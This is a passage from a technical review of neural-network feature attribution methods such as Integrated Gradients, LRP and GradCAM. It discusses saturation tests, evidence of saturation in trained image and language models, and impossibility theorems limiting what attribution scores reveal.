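Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did hardly better than chance on the automaton network, where its scores had no obvious pattern. Gradient times input and LRP credited only the last letter in the automaton network. Resisting saturation in one network therefore does not guarantee useful scores in another network that gives the same answers.

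### When Integrated Gradients returned only zeros

Integrated Gradients failed on a network that predicts the next closing bracket. For a string such as "([", the answer is "]", so the last unclosed bracket should get the most credit. In the examples Hao reports, every gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients, gave every bracket a score of 0. Hao attributes this to a highly saturated tanh with zero gradients.

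Saturation at the input explains the result for gradient times input, but it can't fully explain the result for Integrated Gradients. Hao's weights give the correct closing bracket a score of about 0.76 on the input and 0 on the all-zero baseline. By completeness, exact Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the difference, about 0.76, so a heatmap of zeros must contain a numerical error.

This probably happened because too few points fell where the output rises, as on the clipped line at x = 100. In a version of the network with room for four brackets, the unit that stores an opening bracket computes tanh(800α) at fraction α of the line. The unit's output passes 0.99 by α = 0.0034, so 50 evenly spaced points would all miss the rise. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the network's output would have revealed the problem.

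LRP correctly highlighted the matching bracket in this network because it doesn't use the slope of the tanh. Hao measured a different weakness of LRP on a network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's. The network adds a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. If the gates are fully open, the counter returns to 0 after equal numbers of a's and b's. LRP then gave every letter a score of 0, although each one had changed the counter.

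Hao set the gates to σ(m) and varied how far open they were by changing m from 4 to 12. With a smaller m, the counter leaks slightly and doesn't return exactly to 0. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing equal numbers of a's and b's.

| m | Average counter value after equal numbers | Correct classifications | Blank LRP heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
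| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

The rise from 0.2% to 99.8% doesn't measure vanishing gradients. LRP divides up the output's value, so an output of 0 leaves nothing to divide. When the output is close to 0, exact LRP can give large positive and negative scores that cancel. But Hao's version adds 0.001 to the size of each denominator, which probably shrinks the scores to almost nothing once the counter is much smaller than 0.001. The saturated gates contribute by letting the a's and b's cancel so precisely.

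### Two image patches that are each enough

Khakzar and colleagues ran the two-patch test described earlier on an image network trained on ImageNet. They counted a higher correlation between the patches' scores as better. A separate test used a "null" patch from another class, which they adjusted to have no effect on the output being explained, whether or not the relevant patch was present. A good method should give the null patch little credit, so a lower value is better.

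| Method | Saturation test (higher is better) | Null-patch test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| GradCAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| GradCAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

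GradCAM and GradCAM++ score image regions using activations and gradients from a convolutional layer, usually a deep one. FullGrad combines gradients and biases from all layers. IBA adds noise inside the network and keeps the regions that carry information about the prediction. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction.

Khakzar and colleagues define the null-patch score as the null patch's credit relative to the total, but the figures make more sense as its credit relative to the relevant patch's. Under the stated definition, FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that the relevant patch got no credit, which seems unlikely. Under the other reading, it means that both patches got the same amount.

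Extremal perturbation did worst on saturation because it looks for the smallest region that preserves the output. If either patch is enough, that region contains only one of them. The method finds the region correctly but doesn't divide credit between the patches.

Guided backpropagation had the highest saturation score, followed by the plain gradient and then Integrated Gradients. This reverses the result on the clipped sum, partly because the test scores a method by how well its attributions to the two patches correlate across images. If the plain gradient gives the patches 0.001 and 0.001 in one image and 0.002 and 0.002 in another, the correlation is perfect even though nearly all the credit is missing.

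A method that assigns credit correctly can also get a poor correlation. Khakzar and colleagues aimed for the same output in every image, so the correct score for each patch would be about the same throughout. If a method gave each patch exactly 0.5 in every image, the scores wouldn't vary and the correlation would be undefined. If it gave 0.51 and 0.49 in one image, then 0.48 and 0.52 in another, the correlation would be −1, because completeness fixes the sum of the two scores. Integrated Gradients also gives some credit to the background, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it still lowers the correlation. Reporting each patch's share of the output change would avoid both problems.

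### Why a saturation test needs an irrelevant feature

Guided backpropagation's success in the saturation test has another explanation, as Khakzar and colleagues point out. It credits both patches because it credits almost everything, including the null patch. When an image contains patches for two classes, it highlights both, whichever class is being explained.

A test with an irrelevant feature catches this mistake, but a method that returns only zeros passes it, so both tests are needed to rule out both shortcuts. In XAI-Units, for example, gradient times input got a perfect 0.000 for the irrelevant features of the softmax classifier, but that score doesn't measure whether the method gives enough credit to the relevant ones.

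Of the nine methods in the image study, GradCAM has the best combination of results, with a positive correlation on saturation and little credit for the null patch. But its saturation score is only 0.243, and Khakzar and colleagues suggest that its low resolution may explain why the null patch gets any credit.

Both tests need the same definition of an irrelevant feature. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), a tester who removed only one feature at a time would label both features irrelevant. Khakzar and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the null patch have no effect whether or not the other patch is present. By that rule, x₁ is relevant, because raising it from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. An added input x₃ that the formula never uses is irrelevant in every combination, so the correct scores at (1, 1, 1) are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

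## What does a pass say about trained networks?

A pass on the clipped sum is useful to someone explaining a trained network only if the network also has plateaus and they want to know each feature's contribution. The evidence for plateaus is much stronger for image classifiers than for current language models.

### Do trained networks saturate?

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random ImageNet images, brightened each one gradually from black, and recorded the probability of the network's top class for the original image. All thirty curves flattened, most by 20% of full brightness. Some flattened at probabilities well below 1, so the upper limit on probabilities can't be the only cause. The pre-softmax scores and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too.

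By the chain rule, the slope of such a curve at full brightness equals the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, with black as the baseline. If the curve is flat there, the scores add up to nearly zero, even if the probability has risen from 0 to 0.99. Individual pixels may still have large gradients, because their scores can cancel in the sum.

Part of the flatness comes from the choice of path. A camera is still recognisable at 20% brightness, and Sundararajan and colleagues expected the network to work on dim pictures because its training images presumably included some. If they had uncovered the camera piece by piece, the probability might have kept rising for longer.

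They also checked whether the gradient picked out the right pixels. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the network didn't need them.

For a broader comparison, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels (about a tenth of the image) in each of 150 images, 100 pixels at a time. The probability fell further when Integrated Gradients chose the pixels than when the gradient did. They caution that images with missing pixels look unnatural, so the probability may fall just because the network never saw anything like them in training.

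This comparison used the plain gradient, not gradient times input. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel values, so some of its advantage may come from that multiplication rather than from how it handles saturation.

The other two networks in the paper saturated to different degrees. One predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and its output for 25 active molecules was flat only over roughly the last tenth of the path. The other, an LSTM that predicts the next word, also had flat curves near the actual input. When it predicted "than" with probability 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more", Integrated Gradients scored "more" at 0.66 and the other three words at a total of −0.13. The gradient scored "more" at −0.0009.

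### Why did MNIST give a different answer?

A year later, Shrikumar and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST and concluded that saturation was uncommon there. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to recognise handwritten digits, then used attribution scores to turn one digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they scored each pixel for both classes and erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that favoured 8 most strongly over 3. They measured how far this moved the log-odds between the two classes on 1,000 images.

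Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, with either 5 or 10 intervals. If saturation had often changed which pixels ranked highest, Integrated Gradients should have done better.

However, the experiment used only the order of the pixels. If a plateau had shrunk every score by the same factor, the order and the result would have been the same. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that saturation seldom disturbed the ranking on this network. That is compatible with the near-zero gradient maps that *Null importance* found for the most confident MNIST predictions.

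In an example from the same 2017 paper, flat units did affect a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained the network on artificial DNA sequences containing known patterns. The gradient-times-input scores jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern well enough, then hardly differed between good matches and better ones. The researchers attribute this to the sudden change in slope where a ReLU switches on.

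Later work on ImageNet is consistent with the GoogLeNet result. Miglani and colleagues split the path from baseline to image and found that the class score before the softmax completed 99% of its rise, on average, by 49% of the way along for Inception-v3, 61% for ResNet-50 and 76% for VGG-19. All three networks were trained on the same dataset, so the amount of saturation depends on the network as well as the data.

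### Evidence from language models

All of those measurements date from 2020 or earlier. More recent work concerns language models, but little of it measures saturation directly.

*EAP-GP* (2025) directly measures gradient saturation once, on a single internal connection in a model of the GPT-2 family. As the connection's activation moved between its values for two different prompts, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. The path had only five points, so this result depends on one or two gradients at each end. GPT-2 is also an older model, from 2019.

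In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on four language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. The methods scored internal components instead of input features. To test a ranking, the researchers kept the activations of the top-ranked components, replaced the rest with activations from another prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survived. A ranking learned by training did significantly better than those from either gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

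The result doesn't show how much saturation contributed, because the learned ranking was trained on nearly the same task as the test and could have won without any saturation.

*GrAInS* (2025) compares plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients, on language models and on models that also take images. Integrated Gradients was the most reliable of the three, but here too the reason may be something other than saturation.

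*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that gradients miss influence in flat regions of language models, but doesn't measure how often this happens. In its main comparison, Integrated Gradients gave more weight to an irrelevant passage than to the one containing the answer. The figures are hard to interpret because HETA scores up to 5.10 on a measure that, as defined, can't exceed 1 for a method with no negative attributions.

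Saturation in current large language models is therefore plausible but mostly unmeasured.

### A correct contribution can't predict the effect of a small change

Even if a network does saturate and a method still gives the correct contributions, a user might misread them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input. Such questions include whether a higher credit score would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default, and whether a slight change to a watermark on an X-ray would change the diagnosis.

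The clipped line illustrates the problem. The table compares it with three other functions of one feature, all with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Because there is only one feature, every complete method must attribute the whole change in output to it.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of any complete method | Effect of raising x from 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
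| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises by 0.05 |
| x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls by 0.1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Three of these functions have the same score but respond differently to a small increase in x. The clipped line and the constant function are identical near x = 2, but their scores are 1 and 0.

A user who sees only a score of 1 can't tell x/2, which is rising, from the third function, which is falling. If they answer "rising" 70% of the time, they are right 70% of the time on x/2 and 30% of the time on the third function. The two rates add up to 100% however often they answer "rising", so they do no better than if they had ignored the score and guessed.

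Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input for one feature, and any score.
2. Build a function that has this behaviour near the input and ignores every other feature.
3. Away from the input, continue the function in straight pieces, so that its output at the baseline is lower than its output at the input by exactly the chosen score.

A method that satisfies completeness and linearity must then return the chosen score. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Features the model ignores get 0, so the remaining feature gets the whole change.

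The theorem needs two further assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of inputs the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions built in this way. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can compute any piecewise linear function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP do reveal the slope of linear models, which don't meet it.

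The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues limits how much a user can infer from the scores of Integrated Gradients, which satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. On the four functions in the table, the gradients are 0, 0.5, −1 and 0, which correctly describe each response. The gradient is therefore the better choice for this question, even though it fails the saturation test on the clipped line.

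### Is this only a worst case?

The theorem proves that misleading models exist, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not rare in trained models.

They first consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 0.5 and 1, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of these models. The result needs a further condition on the baselines. With n = 2 and equally weighted baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, which also meets the stated condition, they disagree for only 2%.

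The evidence from trained networks is more useful. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular and three image). For 20 test inputs from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually widely. Then they checked whether attribution scores could predict both results.

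SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. Local methods therefore don't guarantee better results than guessing either, at least for changes of this size.

### Does the theorem count against methods that pass?

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that it measures something other than the effect of a small change. Its score of 1 is correct for the first three functions in the table, since x did raise each output from 0 to 1. On the clipped line, no single score can both pass the saturation test and predict the effect of a small change, because the two require different numbers.

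This reply is sound, but it doesn't help people who misread the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if "effect" only means contribution to the result. If there are two rules, and one of them raises the result by 1 when they are added in one order but lowers it by 1 in the other, that rule's Shapley value is 0.

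Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then choosing a method that solves it directly. Arora and colleagues follow this advice by training a ranking of components to preserve the model's answer when only the top-ranked ones keep their activations. They note that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores don't have to add up to a particular total.

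### Are handcrafted models a fair test?

Another objection is that small handcrafted models don't resemble the networks people want to explain. Lee and colleagues accept that results on the handcrafted networks in XAI-Units may not carry over to real ones, but they defend the approach in three ways. First, a tester can be sure of the right answer only with a synthetic model, because no other kind is certain to behave as intended. Second, the models represent real situations. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Third, the benchmark also includes trained networks for comparison.

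The first argument is convincing when the aim is to find out whether a method can go wrong, because a counterexample needs a known answer but doesn't have to be typical.

A pass is less convincing as evidence of how well a method will do in practice. Lee and colleagues themselves found that zero gradients caused less trouble in their trained networks than in the handcrafted ones. Handcrafted networks can also hide differences. One XAI-Units test measures how much a method's scores change when the input changes slightly, so a lower figure is better.

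| Method | Handcrafted networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| Gradient times input | 1.9 | 96.6 |

On the trained networks, gradient times input is more than five times as unstable as the other two methods. Testing only on the handcrafted networks would not reveal this difference, because all three methods appear equally stable there.

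The two-patch test by Khakzar and colleagues is a compromise. The tester knows that there is a plateau without having designed the network, but is less certain than on the clipped sum exactly how much credit each patch should get, because the rest of the image may contribute too.

### What can a user infer from a failure or a pass?

If the test's expected answer is right and the software has no bugs, one failure disproves the claim that a method always measures contribution, because that claim covers small functions too. The failure doesn't show how often the method will be wrong on a particular network. Gradient times input fails completely on the clipped sum at (1, 1), yet it did about as well as Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

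A pass rules out one error on one function, with one input and one baseline. For Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, checking the total attribution mainly tests the software. A program that passes may still use too few points on a large network, or return noisy scores from a plateau that isn't perfectly flat.

Users can measure saturation directly in a trained network. Besides plotting the output from baseline to input, they can add up the gradient-times-input scores and compare the sum with the change in output. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99 and the scores add up to 0.02, the method has missed about 98% of the rise. A matching sum is weaker evidence because errors in individual scores can cancel, so users should also compare each feature's score with its Integrated Gradients score.

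The next check is to change the features that the method ranks highest and run the model again. Testing every component of a large model this way takes a lot of compute. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing language models, describes using gradients to select candidates first. On a plateau, selecting by plain gradient could discard the features that matter before they are tested. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), it would discard both features. Integrated Gradients would keep both, but the user would have to remove them together to see the output change.

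A good way to find out what a small change to the input would do is to make small changes and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but it can take many runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.
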